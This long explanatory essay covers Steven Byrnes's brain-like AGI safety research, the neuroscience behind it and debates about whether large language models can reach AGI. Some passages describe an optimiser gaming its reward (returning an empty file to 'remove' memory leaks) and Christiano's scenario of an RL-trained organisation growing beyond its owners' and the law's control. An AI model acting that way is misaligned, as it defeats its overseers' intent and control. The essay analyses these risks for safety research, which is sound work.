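# Brain-like AGI and large language models: the dispute over timelines and what it means for alignment research

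## What is in dispute, and the terms it is stated in

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can figure out and do the range of things that people, and groups of people, can. Most AGI safety researchers assume that it will develop from large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, perhaps within about five years. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and an AI safety research fellow at Astera, a California foundation, is instead preparing for AGI that uses the main learning principles of the human brain. It might arrive later than forecast for LLM-based AGI, and he expects it to be far more dangerous.

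People tend to conflate two disagreements, one about what kind of AGI will be built and one about when. Someone can think that LLMs will stall well short of AGI and still expect AGI in the 2030s by another route, which is roughly Byrnes's view. Both questions matter for deciding what safety research to do now, because methods that work on an LLM may not work on a system that learns differently.

### How developers train a language model

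A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights to improve the outputs.

LLM training starts with pretraining, in which developers feed the network enormous amounts of text. At each point in the text, the network outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 50% gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 1% gives 4.6. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. After trillions of tokens, the network can continue nearly any kind of text, including a proof or a computer program.

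Supervised fine-tuning applies the same penalty to a smaller, hand-picked collection, such as good answers to users' questions. Both stages are imitative learning, in which the target is always whatever comes next in the data.

Reinforcement learning (RL) has no such target. The system acts, a rule called the reward function scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers have long used people's ratings as the reward, which makes a model more helpful and polite. The newer and more consequential method is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program checks which are correct, and training raises the probability of the steps that led to the correct ones. RLVR can therefore reward a solution that no person has written down. One of the main disagreements between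 the two camps is how far this takes LLMs beyond their human examples.

Large language models generally stop learning after training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The model's weights stay fixed after deployment, whatever its users tell it. The model can still draw on the text in its context window, and software around it can store notes for later sessions. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his skin.

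Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. Lawfare defines it as a model's ability to update what it has encoded, after its initial training, with information it encounters in use. In *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes sets a stricter standard. He asks for wholly new ways of thinking about the world, each built on the last, and doubts that stored facts can replace them. He argues that no set of notes could give a 15-year-old what twenty years of work in a field would.

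### Reinforcement learning with a critic and a model

The whole programme depends on one variety of RL. Byrnes reduces an RL algorithm to two parts: a procedure for choosing the next action, and one or more update rules that permanently change the weights so that later actions or predictions are better. He gives two examples that learned without expert games to copy. The deep Q network learned Atari games in 2013, and AlphaZero went from random weights to superhuman chess in 2017 by playing against itself.

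What such a system learns to maximise is usually the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for somewhat less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number a little below 1.

Reward may come very late. A game of chess yields a single result after dozens of moves, each of which might have been good or bad. Many systems therefore train a second component, the critic, to estimate how much reward is still to come from a given position. Suppose the critic estimates 5 points. The system then makes a move and collects 1 point, and the critic estimates 7 for the new position. Ignoring the discount, the first estimate should have been 1 + 7 = 8, so training raises it. Training also shifts the actor, the component that picks actions, towards moves that turned out better than the critic estimated.

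A model-based system also learns a model of its surroundings, which it can use to try out a plan before acting on it. In model-based actor-critic RL, a critic scores these plans by their expected reward. Byrnes holds that the human brain runs a version of this that nobody has yet invented as software, with innate drives such as pain and hunger serving as the reward function.

### What alignment asks for

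Byrnes (2026), in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, defines the technical alignment problem as how to build an AGI that has the motivations its designers intended, by choosing its code, training environment and so on. Other researchers include specific motivations in the definition, for instance that the AGI should always be trying to do what its human supervisor wants it to be trying to do. Byrnes does not specify what designers should intend, because he thinks that is an open question. Perhaps the best AGI, for example, would want only to design a better solar cell, and it would count as aligned even though it did not serve anyone's wishes in general.

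Alignment in this sense concerns what a system is trying to do, while safety concerns what happens. An AGI with the wrong motivations would be misaligned even inside a secure enough box, but it would be safe for as long as the box held.

Getting the motivations right is hard because an optimiser will satisfy a reward function in any way it can. A programmer who rewards a system for removing every memory leak from a file may get back an empty file. Byrnes sees no principled line between a clever solution the designers had not thought of and a loophole they had not closed, so he argues that a search strong enough to find the first will also find the second. He grants that today's LLMs mostly interpret such requests sensibly. He attributes this to their having gained most of their abilities by imitating people, and he doubts it will carry over to systems that gain theirs from RL.

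### Where the bar for AGI stands

In *What’s the problem & Why work on it now?*, the opening post of his series, Byrnes's working definition of AGI is an algorithm that can "figure things out", understand what is going on and get things done, using means such as language, science and technology. He holds that adults and their societies can do this, but toddlers, chimpanzees and today's LLMs cannot. By "general" he does not mean "universal", since no algorithm or person can solve every problem.

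That last item is awkward because it builds a verdict on LLMs into the definition, and because "today's" refers to a later date with each revision of the text. Byrnes also refuses to say where AGI begins, saying he has never needed to know. But in January 2026 he added an example that a sceptic can check: writing a business plan, founding the company, and growing it over some years to $1 billion in annual revenue, with no human intervention. He wrote then that LLMs fell "wildly, comically short" of this. They could do some narrow parts of the job, but a person had to keep stepping in to assign tasks and hold the project together. He contrasts this with humans, who run their companies without help from any outside intelligence.

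Byrnes aimed the example at enthusiasts who take top marks on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, as a sign that little is left to achieve. It works against that narrow claim, because an exam does not measure whether a system can keep a project going for years. But it sets a very high threshold. Hardly anyone has built such a company single-handed, and Byrnes's standard of comparison includes whole groups and societies of people. He also counts a large group of AGIs that exchange ideas as an AGI. An AI could take over most of the work of a software firm, or of an AI laboratory, and still not meet this threshold.

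Others define AGI differently. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist interviewed by the University of Rochester, describes it as the attempt to build systems that understand, reason and learn as humans do, with no criterion involving companies or years of independent work. The essay *Real AGI* requires all the cognitive capacities that people have, including several kinds of learning, and calls its definition highly similar to Byrnes's. Forecasters use still other definitions, some tied to particular tests or to the share of jobs a machine could do. Because definitions vary this much, two people who agree on every fact can differ by many years on when AGI will arrive.

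### Brain-like, prosaic and other AGI

Byrnes sorts possible AGIs into three groups. Brain-like AGI uses the ingredients that give people their general intelligence and works for the same reasons, whether its builders copied those ingredients from neuroscience or discovered them independently. Prosaic AGI resembles today's most impressive neural networks. The third group, "other", covers everything else.

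The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the word "prosaic" in November 2016, before the chatbots, in a post on why alignment research should start from existing machine learning. His roundup *My recent posts* lists the piece as "Prosaic AI control" and summarises its thesis: research should first consider AI that involves no "unknown unknowns". He used "prosaic AGI" to mean AGI that would reproduce human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He gave it a better than 10% chance, and thought that if it was possible at all, AI of broadly human level might well arrive within 10 to 20 years, or between 2026 and 2036.

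Christiano expected a superhuman prosaic AGI to come from reinforcement learning and did not have language models in mind. Extending other methods beyond human performance seemed to him to need new ideas. His worked example was an RL-trained organisation that maximises its own profit and grows beyond the control of its shareholders and the law. This is closer to what Byrnes now fears from brain-like AGI than to a chatbot. "Prosaic" now means LLMs in practice, because the leading laboratories are extending LLMs, but the original meaning was wider and overlapped with the category that Byrnes contrasts with it.

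Byrnes treats the division as a planning aid. He compares it to guessing in 1870 whether people would one day fly like birds, like airships, or like neither. The Wright brothers studied soaring birds but did not copy their flapping, used propellers as airships did, and added many ideas of their own, so each guess would have been partly right. Byrnes thinks all three kinds of AGI are likely enough to prepare for, and gives a probability far above 50% that AGI will eventually be brain-like enough to make his work very relevant.

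### Where the lines blur

When a reader asked Byrnes what makes an algorithm brain-like for the purposes of his analysis, he replied that the biggest single factor was probably whether it is actor-critic model-based RL. At least some of his analysis should apply if it is, and probably little of it would if it isn't. He would not commit to more than that because the term covers, as he put it, a thousand different models that work in a thousand different ways. Low-level design matters much less to him. The same network can learn from labelled examples or from reward, and for safety he wants to know which it learned from and who or what computes the signal.

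DeepMind's MuZero passes Byrnes's test because it learns a model of a game without being told the rules, searches through that model for good moves, and has both an actor and a critic. It is not an AGI, so the test identifies a family of algorithms without specifying what would make a member of the family generally intelligent. MuZero is also ordinary deep learning. If a scaled-up descendant reached AGI with no new idea, it would correctly count as prosaic under Christiano's definition and as largely brain-like under Byrnes's test.

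Much the same holds for the learned world models that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, advocates in place of LLMs. In the design he published in 2022, a system predicts the consequences of its actions in an abstract form and searches for the actions with the lowest cost. Part of the cost is built in, and a trained critic estimates the part still to come. The built-in cost is a reward function with the sign reversed, and the critic does the same job as a critic in RL, although LeCun describes the method as planning and wants to use as little RL as possible. For Byrnes's purposes, the design belongs with brain-like AGI, even if it was not based on neuroscience.

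An LLM whose weights keep changing in use is harder to classify, and researchers are now working on such systems. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats the weights as a slow memory and an optimised context as a fast one, and trains the two together. On reasoning tasks, the method needed as little as a third of the data that RL on the weights alone needed. This is still an LLM with better training, and so prosaic. A less clear case would be a model that gathered experience, turned it into training data and retrained itself indefinitely. In the discussion under *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes says that if such a scheme worked, the continual learning would come from the code that assembles the data and runs gradient descent, not from imitation. By his own test, whether the system was brain-like would still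 depend on whether it also planned with a world model and scored its plans with a critic trained on reward.

Byrnes excludes whole brain emulation, a simulation of a particular person's brain in working detail, from his definition of brain-like AGI, even though it is the closest software could come to a brain. In his definition, programmers write the AGI, keeping what intelligence needs and leaving out whatever they can. As evidence that they could leave out a good deal, he points to capable people born without a sense of smell or without a cerebellum. The exclusion makes sense given his concerns, because an emulation would inherit a human's innate drives, whereas the programmers of a brain-like AGI could give it any reward function.

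The last case may be the most important in practice. Suppose LLM agents doing AI research discover a new learning algorithm that becomes the first AGI. Byrnes's definition does not depend on how an algorithm was discovered, so if this one were model-based actor-critic RL, it would be brain-like even though LLMs invented it. A forecaster who had predicted that LLMs would lead to AGI by that date would be right, and so would one who had predicted that LLMs would never become AGI. The first prediction matters more for timelines, and the second matters more for alignment because the new system is the one that someone would have to align.

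In the 2024 revision of his opening post, Byrnes dismissed the boundary question. If neural networks turn out to lack some necessary ability, he wrote, somebody will probably add a component that supplies it, and people can then have a "pointless semantic debate" over whether the result is still prosaic. He has since softened his account of what separates the groups. The same revision listed an ingredient that popular machine-learning methods seemed to lack almost entirely: thoughts that blend immediate actions with flexible long-range plans. After a reader suggested that an LLM agent that writes out its plans might already have it, Byrnes deleted the passage, saying that something like it was true but would take work to pin down. The three groups are useful labels for clusters of likely designs, but they don't classify hybrids well, and the laboratories have good reason to build hybrids.

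### The programme since 2022

Byrnes began publishing his fifteen-post series, "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety", in January 2022. He released one post each Wednesday, as he noted in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series halfway point* when seven were out. The series is about as long as a 300-page book. The early posts argue for an account of how the brain works, the later ones explain what it implies for AGI safety, and the last lists open problems for others to work on.

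He has continued to revise the series. In July 2024 he made a round of edits, which included correcting his estimate of a brain-like AGI's electricity costs after a reader checked the arithmetic. He made a larger revision in January 2026. LLMs are officially outside the series' topic, but he remarks that he has to mention them in more and more places. In that revision he also added the company example and the neutral definition of alignment, and named reward function design as a separate research programme. He gave a rough estimate that superintelligent brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away, but hedged both ends of the range.

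In a further revision in June 2026, Byrnes addressed the mistaken assumption that he must want brain-like AGI built because he works on its safety, as a specialist in rocket-engine safety probably likes rockets. He compares himself to someone who works on earthquake safety. He regards brain-like AGI as a threat model, a danger to describe in advance so that people can prepare for it, and he expects it will probably kill everyone. Because of this view, he tries to write as little as he can about the detailed workings of the cortex. He has said they are the last thing he hopes anyone figures out about the brain, because they would help a great deal with building AGI and only slightly with making it safe.

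Byrnes disputes the opinion that prosaic AGI will happen so soon that no other research programme has a chance. He concedes that if it is, say, five years away, there is almost certainly no need to think about brain-like AGI or any other alternative, but he would be "awfully surprised" if it were that close.

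## The picture of the brain behind the programme

Byrnes thinks the human brain already runs a much better learning algorithm than an LLM's. He thinks researchers might work out how it functions within 20 years, though he would not rule out 5 or 100. He also thinks this algorithm gets its goals from separate circuits that evolution produced, and most of his safety concerns follow from that. His claims about the algorithm and the circuits belong to a theory of the brain that takes up six of the fifteen posts in his series. He presents the theory as his current belief, not as the consensus of neuroscientists, who he thinks never have one.

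### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain by how each part becomes useful. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second post of the series, he says that a part "learns from scratch" if its output at first helps the animal no more often than chance and improves only through learning during the animal's life. A neural network with random starting weights and a memory that starts out empty both learn from scratch in this sense.

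He calls the parts of the brain that fit this description the Learning Subsystem. The main ones are the cortex (the folded outer sheet, which handles perception, language and planning), the striatum (beneath the cortex, which helps select actions) and the cerebellum (at the back of the head, best known for coordinating movement). He counts the hippocampus, which stores memories, as part of the cortex. By his figures, the cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the human brain's volume, the cerebellum about 10%, and the whole subsystem more than 90%.

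The Steering Subsystem makup the rest of the brain, less than 10%, and consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. These figures are approximate. In an earlier *Book review* of a work on the hypothalamus, Byrnes assigned 96% of the brain to learning. He also once counted the pallidum, a region deep in the forebrain, as a learning area, but in 2024 he moved parts of it to the Steering Subsystem.

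Learning from scratch is compatible with much inborn structure. The genome can specify the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each area learns. Byrnes says that 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches of cortex would still count as learning from scratch. He also does not side with nurture against nature. He imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but has no instructions for producing one. The bird could learn the song by trial and error, and people would rightly call the result innate.

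The Steering Subsystem works quite differently. In *Two subsystems*, the third post, Byrnes compares it to what programmers call business logic, the part of a program that implements specific rules, such as which form to attach to a California tax return. The brain's equivalents include rules for which muscles to contract to vomit and when to produce goosebumps. A mouse's brainstem has a circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, often a bird of prey, and connects directly to a circuit for running away.

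The mouse's visual cortex is very good at recognising things, but Byrnes argues that it cannot do this job because it learns from scratch, assigning its neurons to patterns as it goes along. The genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will respond to a dark shape overhead, so it cannot wire them to an escape circuit. The mouse therefore needs a second, cruder visual system whose wiring the genome controls. In mammals, this is the superior colliculus in the brainstem. The neuroscientist David Linden regards having two visual systems as an example of clumsy evolutionary design, whereas Byrnes says he would build an AGI in the same way.

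The Steering Subsystem also trains the rest of the brain. In Byrnes's account, a squirrel's cortex and a human's run similar algorithms, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards things such as social status. In reinforcement learning terms, the Steering Subsystem contains the reward function, which the programmers of a brain-like AGI would have to write themselves.

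Byrnes distinguishes this picture from the "triune brain", a popular theory he calls rubbish, in which evolution added a mammalian brain and then a rational one on top of a lizard brain. The earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had forerunners of both his subsystems, and he thinks that fruit flies have a learning area too. He also sees the two subsystems as working together, like two gears in one machine, rather than as reason competing with urges.

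### One decision, step by step

The sixth post, *Big picture of motivation*, describes how the two subsystems together produce a decision. Suppose someone at a desk is getting hungry.

1. The Thought Generator, roughly the cortex, produces a thought: "I'll walk to the café." What the person sees and knows limits the possible thoughts. They can imagine a cat on the desk, but they cannot make themselves see one that isn't there.
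2. Learned circuits called Thought Assessors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, each use the thought to predict one signal. One predicts the taste of food, another tears, another goosebumps. An assessor in the striatum predicts how good the plan is overall, and this is the critic of actor-critic RL.
3. The Steering Subsystem combines these predictions with its own information about hunger, pain and so on. From these it computes the thought's valence, an overall score for how good or bad it is.
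4. If the valence is high, the thought persists and begins to control the muscles. If it is low, the Thought Generator drops the thought and produces another, such as going to the gym.
5. As events unfold, the Steering Subsystem sends back what each prediction should have been. The assessors adjust, and the Thought Generator becomes more likely to produce thoughts that score well.

The assessors solve the same problem as the mouse's second visual system. The genome cannot refer to a café, because that concept is learned and its location in the cortex cannot be known in advance. But the genome can refer to the output of the assessor that predicts food. The assessors translate any thought into a fixed list of quantities that inborn circuits can use.

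The correction in the last step is closely related to a standard method in RL, temporal-difference learning, which trains a critic on the following error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the critic's estimate in one situation, r is the reward that comes next, V(s′) is the estimate in the situation that follows, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Say the critic's estimate is 6 when the person sets out. The wet walk brings a reward of −1, and then the smell of fresh bread at the café door raises the estimate to 10. With γ at 0.9, the error is −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 6 = 2. If the critic corrects a tenth of each error, its estimate for setting out rises from 6 to 6.2 before the person has eaten anything. If the café had been closed and the new estimate had been 0, the error would have been −7 and the estimate for setting out would have fallen to 5.3.

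Neurons that release dopamine behave much as this equation predicts. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from them in monkeys learning that a signal came before a sip of juice. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training they fired at the signal instead, and if the juice didn't come, their firing dropped at the moment it was due.

Byrnes's model differs from textbook RL in having many predictors instead of one and in letting the Steering Subsystem overrule the critic. An experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge illustrates why he wants this. They taught rats that the appearance of a certain lever meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learned to shrink from the lever. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, although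 they had never tasted the salt water while deprived of salt. A critic that stored only a single value for the lever would still have rated it as bad. In Byrnes's model, the critic does predict something bad, but another assessor predicts salt, and the Steering Subsystem, which tracks the body's need for salt, overrules the critic. The experiment is evidence against the simplest kind of RL but doesn't specifically support Byrnes's design, because a planner that predicted the taste and scored it by the body's current needs would produce the same behavior.

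Long delays are another difficulty, because temporal-difference learning in its basic form carries a correction back by only one step per repetition. If a step takes 0.3 seconds, a month contains more than 8 million steps, yet people can plan a holiday a month ahead without millions of repetitions. Byrnes replies that a single thought can span the whole interval. "I'm getting lunch" is active both on the way to the café and at the first bite, so the critic can learn the value of that thought from one lunch.

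*Social agency*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that people do much planning. In one of Byrnes's examples, a person wants a slice of princess cake and plans to order it. The essay attributes this behaviour to an association between being hungry and ordering food, picked up from other people. That explanation is hard to refute in the cake example, but there is some evidence that even rats compare options in advance. Byrnes cites Johnson and Redish (2007), who recorded from the hippocampus of rats at a fork in a maze and found that the neurons represented first one route and then the other. This supports the part of his model in which an animal considers one thought and then the next. It is much weaker evidence about plans that last for years, which are the ability that matters most for AGI.

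### Experiments on the inborn circuits

The Steering Subsystem is the better-tested half of the theory, because neuroscientists can now switch particular types of cell on and off in a living animal. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard used this technique to study parenting in mice. Her group found neurons in the front part of the hypothalamus that were active when mice cared for pups. Males that have never mated usually attack pups, but when the researchers activated these neurons, the males stopped attacking and groomed the pups. When the researchers destroyed the neurons in females, the females' care for pups broke down.

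Other cells nearby control aggression, and they allow a limited sort of learning. Stagkourakis and colleagues (2020) found that male mice that keep winning fights become more aggressive, because winning strengthens a connection into the hypothalamus. Byrnes interprets this as a counter that tallies victories. He points out that one adjustable number of this kind is very different from the millions or more that a learning algorithm adjusts. He concedes that intermediate cases could exist, but says that every example he has looked at has fallen clearly on one side or the other.

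*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a February 2026 preprint, collects further cases. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells can cause thirst, itching, nausea or something like the experience of social isolation. In people, surgeons who stimulated the hypothalamus or midbrain have recorded despair, shame and extreme generosity. The human cases are few, and because the stimulation was electrical, it probably affected nearby fibres as well as the intended cells.

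The preprint's main evidence comes from maps of every cell type in the mouse brain, which several groups published in 2023. Most types of neuron are in the hypothalamus, the brainstem and other deep regions, although most neurons are in the cortex and cerebellum. The same types recur across the cortex with modest local variations, while most small regions of the brainstem and hypothalamus have types of their own. This is roughly what one would expect if the cortex repeats a general-purpose design and the hypothalamus holds hundreds of special-purpose ones. However, the preprint is not independent support for Byrnes, because its two authors credit him with the idea of the subsystems and he helped them with the writing. It also has not been peer reviewed. The maps are independent of him, but knowing a circuit's cell types is not enough to establish what it computes.

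Byrnes goes further than these experiments by claiming that every human motive, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from the Steering Subsystem. He gives several reasons in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. He notes that researchers have had as much success finding cells for parenting and sociability in the rodent hypothalamus as finding cells for aggression, and he expects the same to hold for humans. He also argues that if MuZero's reward function always returned zero, the program would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. Finally, he cites Hume's law, which holds that no set of facts implies what one ought to do, and argues that without steering the cortex could only build a model of how things are.

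The MuZero argument shows that an RL system needs some reward to learn from, but not that the reward must come from the hypothalamus. It also leaves open whether people acquire some values by imitation, roughly as *Social agency* proposes. Philosophers dispute Hume's law, as Byrnes acknowledges.

### Learning from scratch and its opponents

The other half of the theory, that the cortex starts with nothing useful, is harder to test. Byrnes says few neuroscientists have asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch, so he has had to guess where people stand. He expects Randall O'Reilly and Jeff Hawkins, among others, to agree. O'Reilly builds neural-network models of the brain and has explicitly endorsed the idea for the cortex, and Hawkins distinguishes an "old brain" from a "new brain". The closest match Byrnes has found is *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017) by George Ellis and Mark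 Solms, which separates hard-wired from soft-wired domains along a similar boundary.

His opponents include most evolutionary psychologists, among them Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. They hold that the mind consists of many specialised modules that evolved for particular problems, such as detecting cheats or learning a language. Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thought as a kind of probabilistic program also tend to assume that children start with some built-in grasp of objects and other minds, which would help to explain how they learn so much from so few examples. A third group believes in "evolutionary pretraining", the view that the cortex is a learning algorithm that evolution has already trained, as a developer pretrains a network before fine-tuning it, so it can do useful things from the start.

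Newborns offer a test of whether the cortex learns from scratch, because a cortex that does so cannot be responsible for anything useful they do without learning. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who argue that the cortex has no control over movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. But he also explains why evidence from infants is difficult to use. The behaviour may not be real. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, since flashing lights and bursts of music also make them stick out their tongues. If the behaviour is real, the baby may have learned it, because learning can begin in the womb and a three-month-old has already been awake for about 4 million seconds. If the baby did not learn it, the brainstem may be responsible rather than the cortex.

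Margaret Livingstone's laboratory at Harvard tested this more directly by raising macaques that never saw a face. Adult monkeys normally have patches of cortex that respond specifically to faces. The deprived monkeys did not develop them, although they did develop patches for other things, such as hands, and their visual maps were otherwise normal. This supports Byrnes against the view that evolution installs a face module in the cortex. But the deprived monkeys also showed no preference for looking at faces, which counts against his claim that the brainstem directs a newborn's attention to them, although the preference might have been present at birth and faded through disuse.

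Byrnes gives particular weight to a more technical argument about granule cells. These tiny neurons, found in huge numbers in several parts of the brain, mix incoming signals in many combinations before passing them on. He thinks the fine detail of this mixing is random, partly because genetically identical fruit flies have different connections at the equivalent stage. If so, the next stage cannot do anything useful with the signals until it has learned what they mean. The fly may also provide an exception. In the discussion under *The short-term predictor*, Byrnes mentions a study that found output neurons in the fly's learning centre with additional inputs that seem to bypass the random mixing. Such a circuit could start with a hardwired response and improve it through learning, which would be evolutionary pretraining on a small scale.

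He says that most of his confidence comes from years of assuming the hypothesis and finding that he could explain one fact after another, rather than from this evidence. That is a reason for him to continue, but it should count for less with others, because he himself judges which explanations are satisfying. A weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the cortex learns nearly all its content but starts with some useful biases, would fit most of the same evidence.

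### The argument for a simple core

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs lack and researchers have yet to discover. He cites the brain as proof that this core exists, and argues that it is simple because the cortex looks much the same everywhere, the genome is small, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees.

The human cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. One part of it processes sight, another sound, another language. If these parts all run similar algorithms, the differences must come mostly from what each part learns, much as engineers can train the same kind of network on text, images or music. Byrnes adds that the six-layered cortex shades gradually into an older three-layered kind, which would be odd if the two ran unrelated algorithms. Experiments on ferrets also support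 the idea of similar algorithms. When Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, which normally handles sound, it developed cells that respond to lines at particular angles, as visual cortex does. These cells were arranged in a less orderly way than in normal visual cortex, so the regions are not fully interchangeable. Neuroscientists also distinguish some 180 areas in the human cortex. Byrnes treats the differences between areas as settings of a single algorithm, but no one can confirm that without knowing what the algorithm is.

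The genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so it must contain rules for growing them and for learning. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four and so carrying two bits, which makes 750 megabytes. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections, and even one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, more than 16,000 times the genome's capacity. One bit for each of the 50 billion granule cells in the cerebellum alone would take 6.25 gigabytes.

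The size of the genome is a sound argument against a fully specified adult brain, which nobody defends, but a much weaker argument for a simple algorithm. It sets an upper limit on how complicated the algorithm can be, but that limit is high. A program of the same size, 750 megabytes, would run to nearly 19 million lines at 40 characters a line. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, but the rest could still hold hundreds of inborn modules of the sort Pinker has in mind, especially since compact rules can generate elaborate structures.

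*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* puts the human cortex at twice the size of the chimpanzee cortex after about 6 million years of separate evolution. It attributes the growth mainly to extra divisions of the cells that produce neurons, which yielded more copies of an existing design. Byrnes adds that the human brain, without further redesign, later invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which had any obvious counterpart on the African savannah.

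The short evolutionary distance between apes and humans suggests that evolution needed few innovations to get from one to the other. The design they share could still be complicated, since evolution had hundreds of millions of years to build it. The short distance also helps Byrnes's opponents. By his own definition a chimpanzee does not have general intelligence, so if the two species share an algorithm, having the algorithm is not enough, and much of the difference must come from scale or culture. People who expect LLMs to reach AGI through scale make a similar argument.

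Other critics reject the premise that the brain has a simple core. *Why brains beat AI*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the brain probably uses thousands of information-processing mechanisms that AI lacks, and constantly rewires itself. Byrnes replies to this kind of objection that much of the brain's complexity is optional. He points out that infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage, and he thinks an algorithm made of thousands of special tricks is unlikely to have invented quantum mechanics.

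The Steering Subsystem could be a more serious obstacle, because the learning algorithm needs its signals. Byrnes thinks an AGI would need at least an innate drive like curiosity early in training, and probably something that directs its attention to people and language. He expects the list to be short. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, which is favourable to his theory, suggests it could be longer. Its author proposed in 2016 that evolution built many highly specific training signals for different parts of the cortex. If intelligence depends on most of them, engineers would also have to decode a good deal of the hypothalamus, which would be slow work. According to USC Dornsife's *Neurobiologists help untangle the brain’s life-support network*, the hypothalamus has 65 regions on each side, and researchers found evidence for nearly 8,000 of the 16,770 possible connections among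 them.

### Whether deep learning already works like the brain

Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher with a background in computational neuroscience, sees a much closer resemblance between brains and neural networks than Byrnes does, and holds that today's networks already work on the brain's main principles. There is a good case for this, since a deep network, like the cortex in Byrnes's account, starts with random weights, learns largely by predicting its input, and can use one architecture for many kinds of data. Activity inside language models also predicts activity in the human brain's language areas well. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both have learned to predict human language and might arrive at similar representations by different methods.

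Sceptics have long objected that the networks are nothing like real neurons. The historian of science Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the original mathematical neuron of McCulloch and Pitts was "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems are wired. This matters less to Byrnes and Millidge, who are comparing algorithms rather than anatomy. A more relevant difference is backpropagation, the procedure that works out how much each weight in a deep network contributed to an error. Neurons cannot carry it out in its standard form, because the error signals would have to travel backwards through connections that match the forward ones in strength. Researchers have proposed many substitutes that neurons might be able to perform, and Millidge has worked on one, predictive coding. Byrnes doubts that the brain does anything equivalent across many layers, though he admits he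 has not read all the proposals.

His main reply is that nobody knows how the cortex works. There are dozens of contradictory theories about what its six layers do, and the simulations based on them are toys. He argues that if one of the theories were correct and complete, someone could turn it into a program that did everything the cortex does, including inventing new sciences and running companies. He also objects when people call a future brain-like system "just" another kind of machine learning, because kinds of machine learning differ greatly. Even transformers and the older LSTMs, both designs for language models, improve at different rates as they get more computing power. He expects a brain-like algorithm to need far less computing power than either.

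Byrnes is right that no one has a working model of the cortex, but this doesn't refute Millidge. Engineers could have found the main principles without copying the details, and what is missing could be a few additions, such as a critic and learning that continues during use. In that case, the leading laboratories might reach brain-like AGI through ordinary improvements to their present systems. If Byrnes is right about what is missing, they need a discovery beyond their current methods. Neuroscience cannot yet settle the question, so the dispute depends largely on what LLMs can learn to do.

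## Whether large language models can learn to work out new things

Byrnes expects LLMs to go on improving and never to become AGI. He makes the case across several essays and in long exchanges with readers, and it comes down to four premises:

1. LLMs get most of their abilities from imitative learning.
2. Imitating people who learn does not teach a system to keep learning as they do.
3. RLVR, longer context windows and memory tools do not fill the gap.
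4. AGI needs this kind of learning.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If RLVR can take a model as far beyond its human examples as AlphaZero went beyond human chess, it hardly matters that the model began by imitating people. If LLMs can transform the world without learning the way people do, the first three premises could be true and still make little difference.

### Where an LLM's abilities come from

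The case for imitation starts from how much information each kind of training supplies. Pretraining scores the model at every token. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so a four-character token carries about 4 bits, and 100,000 such tokens carry about 400,000 bits.

In RLVR, an attempt at a hard problem can also run to 100,000 tokens, but all the model gets at the end is a verdict of right or wrong. If it succeeds with probability p, the verdict carries

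H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

That is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0.08 bits when p is 1%, because a nearly certain failure provides little information. Pretraining supplies at least 400,000 times as much information per token.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, estimates that RL on long tasks can yield less than 1 bit per million generated tokens, and about a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same amount of computation. He adds that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. In July 2026, Byrnes used a less extreme estimate, suggesting that RLVR might supply only 0.01% of the information even if it took half of all training compute.

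Byrnes also counts "bits of selection", which measure how much training raises the chance of success, with one bit for each doubling. Suppose a network with random weights would complete a task once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, pretraining raises that to once in 1,000, and RLVR raises it to nine times in ten. Pretraining then contributed about 322 bits and RLVR about 10. The numbers are invented. Byrnes grants that the last 10 bits separate a useless product from a useful one.

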